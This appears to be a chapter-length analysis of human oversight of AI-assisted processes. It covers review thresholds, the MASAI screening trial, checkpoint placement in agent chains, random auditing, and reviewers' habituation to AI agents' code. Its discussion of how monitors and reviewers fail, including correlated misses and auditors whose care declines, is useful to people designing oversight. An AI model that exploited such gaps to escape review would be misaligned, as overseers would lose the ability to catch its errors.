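GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly on its own and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%, so they would rank as equals on accuracy. To qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, or 147 and 111 of the 375. If answers had been chosen for review at random, the formula gives about 48% as the share either system would have needed reviewed to reach the target plus the margin. Both systems' confidence ratings therefore reduced the amount of review needed, and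 Sonnet 5's reduced it more, although part of the difference could be chance.

No clinician reviewed these answers. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, so no policy could achieve more than 90% reliability. The assumption may be optimistic, because reviewers get the cases that are hardest for the systems. If they resolved only 80%, reliability would fall by about four points for GPT-5.4 and three for Sonnet 5, which would remove most of the margin. Chatrath and colleagues sensibly propose reporting with each result the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still qualify. A hospital could then compare its own reviewers' success rate with that number.

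### The MASAI trial

The best test of risk-based review in practice is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to Sweden's standard reading by two radiologists or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist then read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

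*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the software reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, from two readings per woman to about 1.1. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them was useful.

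A higher detection rate does not show how many cancers the radiologists missed. For that, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the full results in January:

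| Outcome | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the software would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the software passed. The trial does not establish that the software reduced interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The increase in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

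This is good evidence that a screening program can cut the second reading of low-risk mammograms without missing many more cancers. But every mammogram still had at least one human reader, so the trial is not evidence for removing people altogether. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the software also gave the radiologists decision support. The effect of that support cannot be separated from the effect of the scores in this trial. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* reports that Kristina Lång, one of the researchers, said cost-effectiveness and later screening rounds still needed study.

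A flag may be least useful for the errors that people are most likely to miss. When researchers applied the version of the software used in MASAI to other women's mammograms, it gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45.0% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had just one reader.

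### When a mixture is best

Checking a share of identical cases can also make sense if unreviewed errors spread. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a purchasing agent that misreads a supplier's web page and places 40 bad orders before anyone looks. A person checking 22% of the orders at random would, on average, see the first bad order by the fourth or fifth and could stop the rest.

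In their model, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, and h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when such actions are rare. The number β sets how quickly the harm per action grows as more actions go unreviewed. The average cost per action is

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

If β is zero, T(a) is a straight line and its lowest point is at one end. The company should review everything if h is greater than c and nothing if h is less. If β is positive, the line curves upward and the lowest point can lie in between. Setting the slope, −c + h + 2βha, to zero gives

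a* = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

Darapaneni and colleagues work through examples with β = 1.5. For an agent whose harm per action is "a third of review cost", they give a* as 0.78, but the formula gives 0.67. The formula does give 0.78 when the ratio of harm to review cost is 0.3, so they probably rounded the ratio. At a ratio of 0.8, the formula gives 0.08, as they say, and a company should review almost everything.

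Reviewing nothing has the lowest total cost when the harm per action, h, is no more than c ÷ (1 + 2β), where c is the review cost. With β = 1.5, the harm per action must be at most a quarter of the review cost. The claim that full autonomy is not worthwhile when errors spread is therefore too strong.

Reviewing only some actions may save very little, even where it is the best choice. If c is $20, h is $6 and β is 1.5, reviewing everything costs $20 an action, reviewing nothing costs $15, and the best mixture costs $14.56. The model assumes that review prevents all the harm, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. It explains why a company might check a sample of low-risk actions, but the company cannot yet use it to decide how large the sample should be.

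Gordon and Loeb's work on information security suggests spending no more than about a third of the expected loss on controls. This limit assumes that each additional dollar buys less protection than the one before. That assumption fails for an insurer that cannot tell its claims apart, because the last review saves as much as the first. Under the basic rule, the insurer could spend up to 42% of its expected loss on review and still come out ahead.

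### What queues do to the threshold

A review costs more than the reviewer's wages when other cases are waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts and repairs the errors it misses. The team should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds

θ ÷ (κ × K)

Here K is the loss from a missed error, κ is how quickly review removes risk, and θ is the cost of reviewer time, including the delay to everyone else in the queue. This is the same threshold as before, except that θ now depends on how busy the team is.

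In the worked case, risky drafts become more common. The team goes from being busy 50% of the time to 62%, yet the average wait more than doubles, partly because missed errors come back as long repairs. The cost of reviewer time triples because each minute spent on one draft now holds up more work, and the threshold for review rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers therefore check less, even though more drafts need checking. A draft with a 40% chance of error would have had about 40 minutes of review before but now gets about six.

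The same could happen to the insurer after a hailstorm. If each review delays other claims at a cost of $15, its full cost is $35 and the threshold rises to 0.83%, just above the average risk. Reviewing every claim would then no longer be worth the cost, unless storm claims were riskier than usual. But the model assumes a fixed team size, and an insurer that can bring in competent temporary reviewers at $25 a claim would do better to hire them than to stop reviewing.

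Missed errors can also make tasks wait longer, even when AI reduces the average time spent on each one. Suppose a person takes an hour on average to do a task alone. With AI, she spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts come back for repairs that average more than two hours. AI saves nine minutes per task on average. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait before work starts is 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, because a few long repairs delay the tasks behind them. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours. For identical tasks, Bartolucci and Vivo find that the wait is shortest when the team uses AI for all of them or none.

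The researchers use illustrative numbers, not measurements from a workplace, and warn that people who learn a fixed threshold can aim just below it. If the insurer never reviewed claims under $2,000, a fraudster could submit many claims for $1,900. Random checks below the threshold make this riskier for the fraudster and show the insurer which errors its flag misses.

### Limits on catastrophic loss

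The threshold minimizes the average cost, so it can favor an option that risks a ruinous loss. Suppose one way of paying claims loses $3 million every year. Another loses $1 million in 99 years out of 100 and $150 million in the other, an average of $2.49 million a year. The second is cheaper on average, but the $150 million loss would bankrupt an insurer with $100 million in reserves.

Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by letting a company add a risk limit to its reliability target. The company can cap either the probability of a severe event or the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes. In the worst 1% of years, the insurer's average loss under the second arrangement is $150 million, so a $100 million cap rules it out. In the worst 5%, the average is about $31 million, and the same arrangement passes. The choice between 1% and 5%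 can therefore matter more than the size of the cap. Choosing the safer arrangement to meet the limit costs the insurer an extra $510,000 a year on average.

Human review is often too weak to meet such a limit. Suppose the insurer pays 1,000 large commercial claims a year, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a ruinous overpayment. The chance of at least one ruinous overpayment in a year is 63%. A reviewer who catches 42% of these overpayments lowers that chance to 44%. Reducing it below 1% would take nine such reviewers on every claim, even if their misses were independent. A cap on the size of any automatic payment would work better, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the error.

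Small claims can also add up to a large loss if one fault affects them all. If a redesigned form caused 600 wrong payments in a week, the insurer would lose $6 million, though no single claim would look dangerous. The insurer could stop this with a limit on total daily payments, but not with a threshold that treats each claim separately.

As with deaths in driverless cars, a company can rarely show from experience alone that it meets such a strict limit. To meet its limit, the insurer must keep ruinous overpayments to about 1 in 100,000 claims. Confirming that rate would take some 300,000 large claims without a ruinous overpayment, or 300 years at the insurer's current volume.

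## Where in the process should people check?

The insurer's reviewer works from extracted data at the end of the process and catches 42% of the errors that reach her. She might catch far more at another stage, or if she had the original documents. Moving a check can sometimes help an insurer more than adding one.

### Inspection on a production line

Factory managers faced this problem long before claims were automated. A product passes through several stages, each of which can introduce a defect, and an inspector can check it after any of them. Inspecting early avoids further work on defective products, but inspecting later can catch defects from more stages.

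Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, showed that a factory minimizes its total cost by inspecting either every item or none at each inspection point. Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, explains that this holds when each inspection costs the same and the cost of shipping defects rises in proportion to their number. The insurer that could not tell its claims apart likewise had to choose between checking all of them and checking none.

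The factory still has to choose where to inspect. With ten stages, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. *Dynamic programming* shortens the search by working backward, finding the cheapest way to finish from each point and reusing those answers for earlier points. White (1969), in *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, treats the problem as a search for the shortest route from the first stage to the customer, with a stop at each inspection. If inspectors catch and repair every defect, the product leaves each stop free of defects, so the cost of the next leg depends only on where that leg starts and ends, and ten stages have only 66 possible legs.

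Suppose a factory builds radios in three stages. The first stage introduces a fault in 10% of radios, and the second and third in 5% each. An inspection costs $2 and finds every fault introduced since the previous inspection. A repair costs $20 for each stage that workers have to redo, and a fault that reaches a customer costs $100.

The factory can find the cheapest inspection plan by working backward from the last stage. After an inspection at stage 2, inspecting again at stage 3 costs an average of $3 a radio ($2 plus 5% of $20), less than the $5 cost of letting stage 3's faults through. After an inspection at stage 1, the cheapest choice is to skip stage 2 and inspect at stage 3, for $5. From the start, the total is $9 if the first inspection is at stage 1 ($4, then $5), $10 if it is at stage 2 ($7, then $3), $11 if it is at stage 3, and $20 with no inspections. The cheapest plan is therefore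 to inspect after stages 1 and 3. If an inspection cost $5 instead of $2, a single one at the end would be cheapest, at $14.

Trippi points out that a fault may be easy to test for until the casing goes on and impossible afterwards. If stage 3 adds the casing and hides all earlier faults, the cheapest plan must include an inspection after stage 2, and its cost rises to $10. Trippi also found that the exact placement of inspections did not affect total cost much. The same is true in the radio example, where several plans cost $10 or $11, while skipping inspection entirely costs $20.

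Trippi's model assumes that inspectors never miss a defect, so it is a poor guide to human review. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed for inspectors' mistakes and still solved the problem with dynamic programming. They found that the best policy at a stage usually, but not always, has a single boundary between inspecting and not inspecting. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, also modeled inspectors whose error rates vary unpredictably. Given the evidence on workload and rare errors, most human reviewers' error rates probably vary this way too.

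Imperfect inspection also makes the models much harder to use. *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) describes work with a Hewlett-Packard plant where inspection made up about half of manufacturing costs. Every circuit board went through three rounds of tests, and managers suspected this was too many. About 55% of the components that the plant rejected in the first round were good. Chevalier and Wein used a model to recommend rounds 1 and 3 for one type of board, round 2 alone for a second, and rounds 2 and 3 for a third. They estimated that these changes would cut the combined cost of testing, repairs and shipped defects by 20%, 23% and 6.5% respectively.

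These savings are extrapolations. The plant had always tested every board at every stage, so it had no records of how well the second round works on boards that skipped the first. An insurer that moves its reviewer will have the same gap in its records.

### Checking claims early or late

Suppose the insurer's reviewer works right after extraction and compares the extracted data with the claimant's documents. She misses 20% of extraction errors and corrects the rest. In 100,000 claims, that leaves 400 of the 2,000 extraction errors. They produce 240 wrong scores, of which the automatic check misses 120. She does nothing about the scoring program's own mistakes, which account for another 199 escapes. (There were 196 before. The scoring program also gets 1% of the corrected claims wrong, and the check misses about three of those.)

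| Human review | Escapes from extraction errors | Other escapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 196 | 796 |
| At the end, extracted data only | 420 | 39 | 459 |
| After extraction, with documents | 120 | 199 | 319 |
| Both of these | 84 | 40 | 124 |
| At the end, with documents | 120 | 39 | 159 |

The early reviewer does better than the late one because extraction errors cause three-quarters of all escapes and she can see them directly. She sees a misread invoice as a mismatch between two figures, but by the end of the process it looks like a plausible claim with a score that fits the data. She would still do better than the late reviewer if she missed up to about 43% of extraction errors.

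The two reviewers also complement each other, because each is good at catching the errors the other tends to miss. Early review alone leaves 40% of the escapes and late review alone leaves 58%. Multiplying these shares predicts 184 escapes with both, but there are only 124, because the reviewers' misses have a negative covariance.

At $20 a review and $10,000 an error, early review is worth a net $2.77 million or so a year and late review $1.37 million. Adding late review to early review would prevent another 195 escapes, worth $1.95 million, but cost about $2 million, so reviewing every claim twice would not pay for itself. A second reviewer would be worth her wages only if she concentrated on the riskiest claims. Early review may be slower than late review because the reviewer has to open the documents, but it remains the better choice as long as it costs less than about $34 a claim.

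In the last row of the table, the end reviewer also has the documents and misses 20% of both kinds of error. Only 159 errors escape, half as many as with early review, so the early reviewer's advantage came from the documents, not the timing. But an end reviewer who has to check both the data and the score will need more time for each claim, and her detection rate could fall if she doesn't get it.

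### Four agents and 346 planted errors

Errors can become harder to find as a process continues. Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a chain of four AI agents. The first extracts figures from a company's filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a report, and the fourth checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 financial questions and altered 346 figures immediately after the first stage, most of them by 15% to 40%.

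In one example, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The second agent uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, and the third attributes the increase to supply problems. A reader of the report would have to work back through the calculation to find the error. When GPT-4o checked each agent's output without the filings, it flagged 72.0% of the errors after the first stage but 50.9% after the last. Some of the drop may be due to errors that had disappeared from the text by the last stage.

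In the main experiment, Singh and Pawar compared three arrangements:

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Gates after each of the first three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Consistency score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates were automatic. At each one, a program compared the figures in the agent's output with reference values and passed any corrections to the next agent. The check at the end used the same program but could not correct anything, so the gap between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably due to variation between runs.

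Singh and Pawar's experiment changes both where the check is and whether anything can be done about its findings, so it does not isolate the effect of timing, as they say it does. An end check that could send a report back might have removed many more errors. They also planted every error just after the first agent, so each one reached the first gate in its simplest form. The experiment cannot show how well early gates protect against mistakes by the later agents, because those mistakes never pass through an early gate.

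The gates also led to gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate flagged an error, the next agent left out the wrong figure without putting in the right one. These gaps seem to explain much of the lower consistency score. However, the scoring model did not have the correct figures, so a fluent report with a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

### Do three gates work as three?

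Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of passing the next gate depends only on its current form and not on how it got there. The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. The model multiplies the miss rates to get the share that passes all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The model predicts that 10.6% of errors pass every gate. The gates together flagged 76.9% of errors, so 23.1% passed, more than twice the prediction. Singh and Pawar compare the 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived to the final report. This makes the model look more accurate than it is, because some errors that pass every gate still drop out before the final report.

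The gates' failures were strongly correlated. The first gate missed 85 errors. If the model were right, the other two would have caught about 48 of them, but they caught five. This is not surprising, because all three gates ran the same program. If the program cannot match a figure at one gate because of an unusual format or unit, it will probably fail at the others too.

The 10.7% rate at the last gate appears to be a share of all 346 errors, although only about a quarter of them were still in the text at that point. If each gate flagged only errors that were still present, the three gates caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the errors that reached them. Errors still seem harder to catch once a writer has worked them into prose, but the last gate was more effective than the 10.7% suggests.

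For an insurer, the experiment is good evidence that a check with the right answers can stop errors early if the next stage acts on its corrections. It is weak evidence of how well a person would do in the same place. It also suggests that three copies of one check are only slightly more useful than one.

### When should an agent stop and ask?

The three gates added about 0.9 seconds to a run, but a person has to stop what she is doing to check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the stopping points that take the least time overall. They first watched eight people supervise commercial AI agents. When the final result was wrong, most went back to the beginning, read the steps until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

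Their model adds up the time for each part of this routine. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and next checks at step j. If T(i, j) is the expected time from there to the end of the task, and T*(k) is the lowest expected time after confirming step k, then

T(i, j) = time to confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [time to diagnose, correct and redo + T*(m − 1)]

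The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j. As on the production line, dynamic programming starts at the last step and works backward to find the best next check from every point.

The benefit of an extra check partway through a task depends on where the error is. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a ten-step task, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. If she also checks after step 5, it redoes four, which takes 80 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 10, the extra check takes up her time without saving any rework.

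Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the model's intermediate checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The checks shortened tasks by about 29% when errors came early and 2% when they came in the middle, but lengthened tasks by 4.5% when errors came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

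The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every task in this comparison contained an error. About a third of such tasks would have no errors at the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, and extra checks on those tasks only take time. More reliable agents would also need fewer checks. An agent with 91% accuracy per step completes a 12-step task without error about 32% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy does so about 89% of the time.

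The participants compared the model's checks only with a single check at the end. The study therefore supports checking along the way but does not show that people would do worse with a simple rule such as stopping every four steps. The model also assumes that people always recognize an error when they check, but in the earlier observations, participants failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials. A user who misses an error during a check may treat all the steps before that check as correct and never return to them.

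### Why Sherlock checks the last step first

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) recommends a different order. A company that can check only one step would check the last. A second check would go on the first step, and any others on the intermediate steps that combine the most inputs.

Sherlock's order for checking steps is based on an experiment with planted faults. The researchers altered the instructions, context or output of each step in more than 100 automatically generated workflows and measured how much the final answer suffered. Faults at the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults at the first step came next, since a misread instruction can affect everything that follows. Faults in the middle did the least damage because later steps often corrected them. With the same budget for checks, Sherlock's order produced more accurate answers than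 random or evenly spaced checks.

This measure of damage is close to a propagation probability for each step, but it leaves out how often the step fails and how likely a person checking it is to notice. A step that does great damage when it fails may still be a poor place for a check if it almost never fails, or if nobody can tell when it has.

Some of the disagreement with Singh and Pawar comes from the design of the experiments. Ro and colleagues planted faults at every step, and their checks, which were also AI models, could revise the last step's output. Singh and Pawar planted errors at one early point and gave the final check no way to fix them.

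The claims example can support either recommendation. If the end reviewer has the original documents, a check at the end leaves 159 escapes and an early check leaves 319, so a single check belongs at the end. Without the documents, the end check leaves 459 escapes and the early check is better. If the insurer can make two checks, both recommendations favor checking the first and last steps. They can also agree on a single early check if the first step is irreversible, because that step is then also the last chance to prevent the harm.

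### Before the point of no return

To save time, Sherlock lets later steps run while a check is still in progress and discards their results if the check changes the output substantially. This works well for drafts and calculations, but a company can't take back an e-mail that a customer has read, and it may never recover a payment.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that people should focus their attention just before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse. If a user has to approve every click, she might as well do the task herself, and she may stop reading the requests. A travel agent program should instead stop once, before it buys the ticket, and show her the exact itinerary, the travelers and the final price. A single approval at the end of the task is not always enough. For example, a programmer can review an AI agent's code before adding it to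 the shared version, but that is too late if the agent's tests have already sent data to an outside service.

The insurer's irreversible step is payment. Suppose the end reviewer does the same work after the money has gone out, and the insurer can recover half of each wrong payment she finds. She still catches 337 errors, but catching them now saves $1.68 million instead of $3.37 million. The reviews cost $2 million, so they are worth paying for only if they happen before payment.

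A check just before the irreversible step covers the most possible errors, but the evidence may be gone by then. The insurer can check before the scoring program reduces the documents to a number, or keep the documents attached to the claim so that the final reviewer can open them. The second option may be cheaper than an extra round of review. Singh and Pawar similarly suggest that AI agents could pass along figures with citations instead of free text, but they did not test this. Checks can also come too early. Most of Knight Capital's checks came before its order router, when the orders were still correct.

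Companies seldom publish enough about these choices for outsiders to judge them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Only six clearly described where the checkpoints were, and only four clearly showed that whoever checked the work was independent of the system that did it. These counts measure disclosure rather than safety, because the systems may have controls that their developers did not describe. One person also did most of the classification.

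A check's independence depends on what evidence the checker sees as well as on who does the checking. Shi and DiFranzo note that a person who sees only the agent's own summary may have the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose the lender asks an officer to approve each loan just before payment. If her screen shows only the recorded income of $32,000 and a risk score calculated from it, the figures agree and she has no reason to object. If it also shows the payslip image, she can see that the applicant earns $3,200.

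## When should oversight be tightened or relaxed?

The insurer's best review policy depends on how often claims are wrong, and that rate can change after a software update or a hailstorm. The insurer therefore has to repeat the decision. It estimates the error rate, compares it with limits it set in advance, changes the amount of review if necessary, and collects new data for the next estimate.

### Two limits instead of one

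Suppose staff audit 1,000 randomly chosen claims a month against the original documents and count the wrong scores that got past the automatic check. At the usual rate they would find about eight. The insurer can express its belief about the average monthly count as a *gamma distribution*, which is used for average counts as the beta distribution is used for proportions. Gamma(a, b) has a mean of a ÷ b, and after a month with k errors the insurer updates it to Gamma(a + k, b + 1).

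With a Gamma(8, 1) prior, the insurer expects eight errors a month and gives that estimate as much weight as one month of audits. A month with 16 errors updates the prior to Gamma(24, 2), which raises the estimate to 12, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 17. If the prior rested on a full year of audits, Gamma(96, 12), the same month would raise the estimate to only 8.6. A long record keeps the insurer from overreacting to one bad month, but it also delays the response to a real change, so the insurer may want to give older months less weight.

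The cheapest policy at the usual error rate was to review only the flagged claims, which make up 10% of the total and contain 70% of the errors. If the flag keeps working equally well, reviewing the other claims becomes worth the cost when audits show about 14 errors per 1,000, so that is a natural threshold for tightening oversight. If the insurer also relaxed oversight at that threshold, it would hire and dismiss reviewers every few months when the estimate hovered around 14. To avoid this, it could wait until the estimate falls below 10 before it goes back to reviewing only flagged claims.

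At an estimate of 12, the insurer keeps its current review policy. If it is already reviewing every claim, reviewing the unflagged ones costs about $23,000 a month more than it saves. That loss is worth accepting if frequent switching would cost more.

The audit has to count every error that passes the automatic check, including those that a reviewer later catches. If it counted only the errors that reviewers missed, more review would lower the count, and the insurer would relax oversight again even though the claims were no better.

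### Errors in claims that nobody reviews

When the insurer goes from reviewing every claim to reviewing only flagged ones, its reviewer finds 30% fewer errors, but 22% more go undetected. With no review, the insurer would learn only of errors that claimants reported, and overpaid claimants seldom report them. A manager who relaxes review whenever staff find fewer errors could therefore keep relaxing it until no claims are reviewed.

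Random audits of the unreviewed claims solve this problem, provided the insurer weights the results correctly. Suppose auditors check all 10,000 flagged claims and a random 5% of the other 90,000, and catch every error in the claims they check. They find about 557 errors in the first group and 12 in the second. Each of the 12 stands for 20 errors, because a claim in that group had a 1-in-20 chance of an audit. The estimate is 557 + 240, or about 800, which is close to the true number. The 240 is based on only 12 errors, so the true figure for the unflagged claims could plausibly be anywhere from 140 to 420.

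Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use this weighting in a rule that adjusts the amount of auditing after each error. The AI system gives every decision a confidence score. An auditor checks all decisions below a threshold and a random share of the rest. The company chooses α, the share of errors that may go unaudited. When an audit finds an error, the threshold moves by

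step size × (1 − audit probability − α) ÷ audit probability

Suppose α is 10% and the random checks cover 5% of high-confidence decisions. Decisions below the threshold are always audited, so an error there lowers the threshold by a tenth of a step. An error found in a random check raises it by 17 steps, enough to offset 170 errors found below the threshold. In the long run, the increases and decreases balance when 10% of errors go unaudited.

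The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, but it is weak when errors are rare. With a step size of 0.01 and the insurer's 796 errors a year, it would ensure only that the unaudited share of errors was within 15 percentage points of the 10% target. Gibbs and colleagues also give a version that limits unaudited errors as a share of *all* decisions. Over 100,000 claims, that share could exceed its target by at most 0.12 percentage points on average. In tests on two collections of chatbot responses, the unaudited share of errors stayed close to the target, though it was slightly too high for two of the three methods on one collection. Errors made up 21% and 30% of the responses, so the tests are weak evidence about a process with an error rate below 1%.

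A small number of audits is also unlikely to find rare errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether researchers still understand work that AI has helped produce. By its calculation, if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At the insurer's error rate of 0.8%, the same chance requires about 570 audits.

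### Auditors who make mistakes

Gibbs and colleagues assume that auditors are always right. If auditors instead missed half the errors they checked, at random, the threshold would still settle at the same point, with 10% of errors unaudited. But auditors would also miss half of the other 90%, so 55% of all errors would escape, and the audit records would look the same as if the target had been met.

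Mistakes in the other direction matter too. If auditors catch 75% of the eight wrong scores in 1,000 claims and wrongly object to 0.5% of the correct ones, they report six real errors and five false ones. The estimate of 11 is too high, even though the auditors miss a quarter of the errors. If the insurer knows both rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

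Here that is (0.011 − 0.005) ÷ (0.75 − 0.005), or about 0.8% again. The detection rate can come from seeded errors, and the false alarm rate from a second opinion on a sample of objections.

The worst case is an auditor who gradually becomes less careful. If her detection rate falls from 80% to 40% over a year, reported errors fall by half even if the claims have not improved, and the insurer may cut review just when its audits have become unreliable. The insurer therefore needs to plant errors in the audits when it sets them up and regularly afterwards.

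### Live risk networks on ships

A ship entering fog can't wait a month for a new risk estimate, as an insurer can. Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, built a controller that gets its risk estimates from a Bayesian network running during the voyage. They identified hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis and used the results to build the network. The controller weighs risk against operating cost and can change the ship's active machinery, control mode and speed.

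An example with invented figures shows how such a rule works. Suppose running aground costs $20 million. In fog, the network's estimated chance of grounding is 1 in 10,000 at full speed and 1 in 100,000 at half speed, so the expected losses are $2,000 and $200. Running the ship costs $500 for the passage at full speed and $900 at half speed. The totals are therefore $2,500 and $1,100, and the ship slows down. In clear weather, the chances fall to 1 in 200,000 and 1 in a million, the totals are $600 and $920, and the ship returns to full speed.

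In a case study, Johansen and Utne's controller chose the machinery, control mode and speed that were best according to its risk model as conditions changed along a route. This shows that the controller works as designed, but not that the model's probabilities are right. Observations of fog or traffic update the network's estimate of the current situation, but they do not usually correct its probability tables. If a sensor fails in fog more often than the table indicates, someone has to discover that from past voyages.

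The planner in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) starts with a network that gives a range of possible severities for each hazard, then condenses these severities into one score for choosing a route. The paper cites a recent survey that found no agreement on which risk measure to use for autonomous systems.

*A risk comparison framework for autonomous ships navigation* describes four modes: manual control, remote control, autonomous control and a fail-to-safe mode. When an autonomous ship meets a situation it cannot resolve, slowing down is not always enough, and control may pass to an operator on board or ashore. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) distinguishes remote operators who watch the ship and decide when to take over from those who stay on standby until they receive a request to take over.

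An operator on standby depends on the system to detect when it needs help and alert her early enough. If she needs ten minutes to understand the situation, a ship traveling at 12 knots has to alert her at least two nautical miles before the hazard. The system should therefore base its alerts on the risk ten minutes ahead rather than the current risk.

### Letting a safe record grow

A company with no failures so far may want to use its system more widely. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how aircraft makers can justify wider use in stages. Airbus A320-series aircraft had flown more than 62 million flights, but flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. No test program could support a claim about the type's whole lifetime, but one can support a claim about the first six months with a small fleet. The flights in those six months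 then provide evidence for the next, larger stage.

How large can the next stage be? Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, but cannot say how often it would fail if it had one. The conservative method from the road-testing work then gives these worst-case results:

| Size of the next stage, compared with the safe record so far | Lowest chance of completing it without a failure |
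|---|---|
| One tenth | 99.6% |
| The same | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 92.7% |

If every stage is as large as the whole record before it, the worst-case risk stays at 2.6% each time. To reduce the risk, the company has to expand more slowly than its evidence accumulates. As with the road tests, the result depends on the initial 90%. The argument also applies only to software that might have no faults. The insurer's scoring program will certainly make errors, so the insurer has to base each expansion on a measured error rate.

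Evidence from one setting has limited value in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example for driverless cars in which confidence starts at 80%. After 200 safe scenarios in a new setting, confidence rises to 84.4% without earlier evidence, or to about 89.9% with 1,000 safe scenarios from the old setting. Beyond those 1,000, more evidence from the old setting adds very little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two settings are alike. The example assumes that the new setting is easier, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios, compared with 14% in the old one.

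### Earned confidence or habit?

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence of how people relax their supervision, because the software records each approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed use of the company's agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

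Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though an agent that runs without approvals also gives users more occasions to interrupt, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025 while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as we would expect if their confidence in the agent was earned.

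*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

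Yu and colleagues think that habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, mainly because approvals rose while comments fell. This is weak evidence, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. They had no direct measure of code quality, as they acknowledge, and the agents received updates during the study. The change could therefore reflect either habit or earned confidence.

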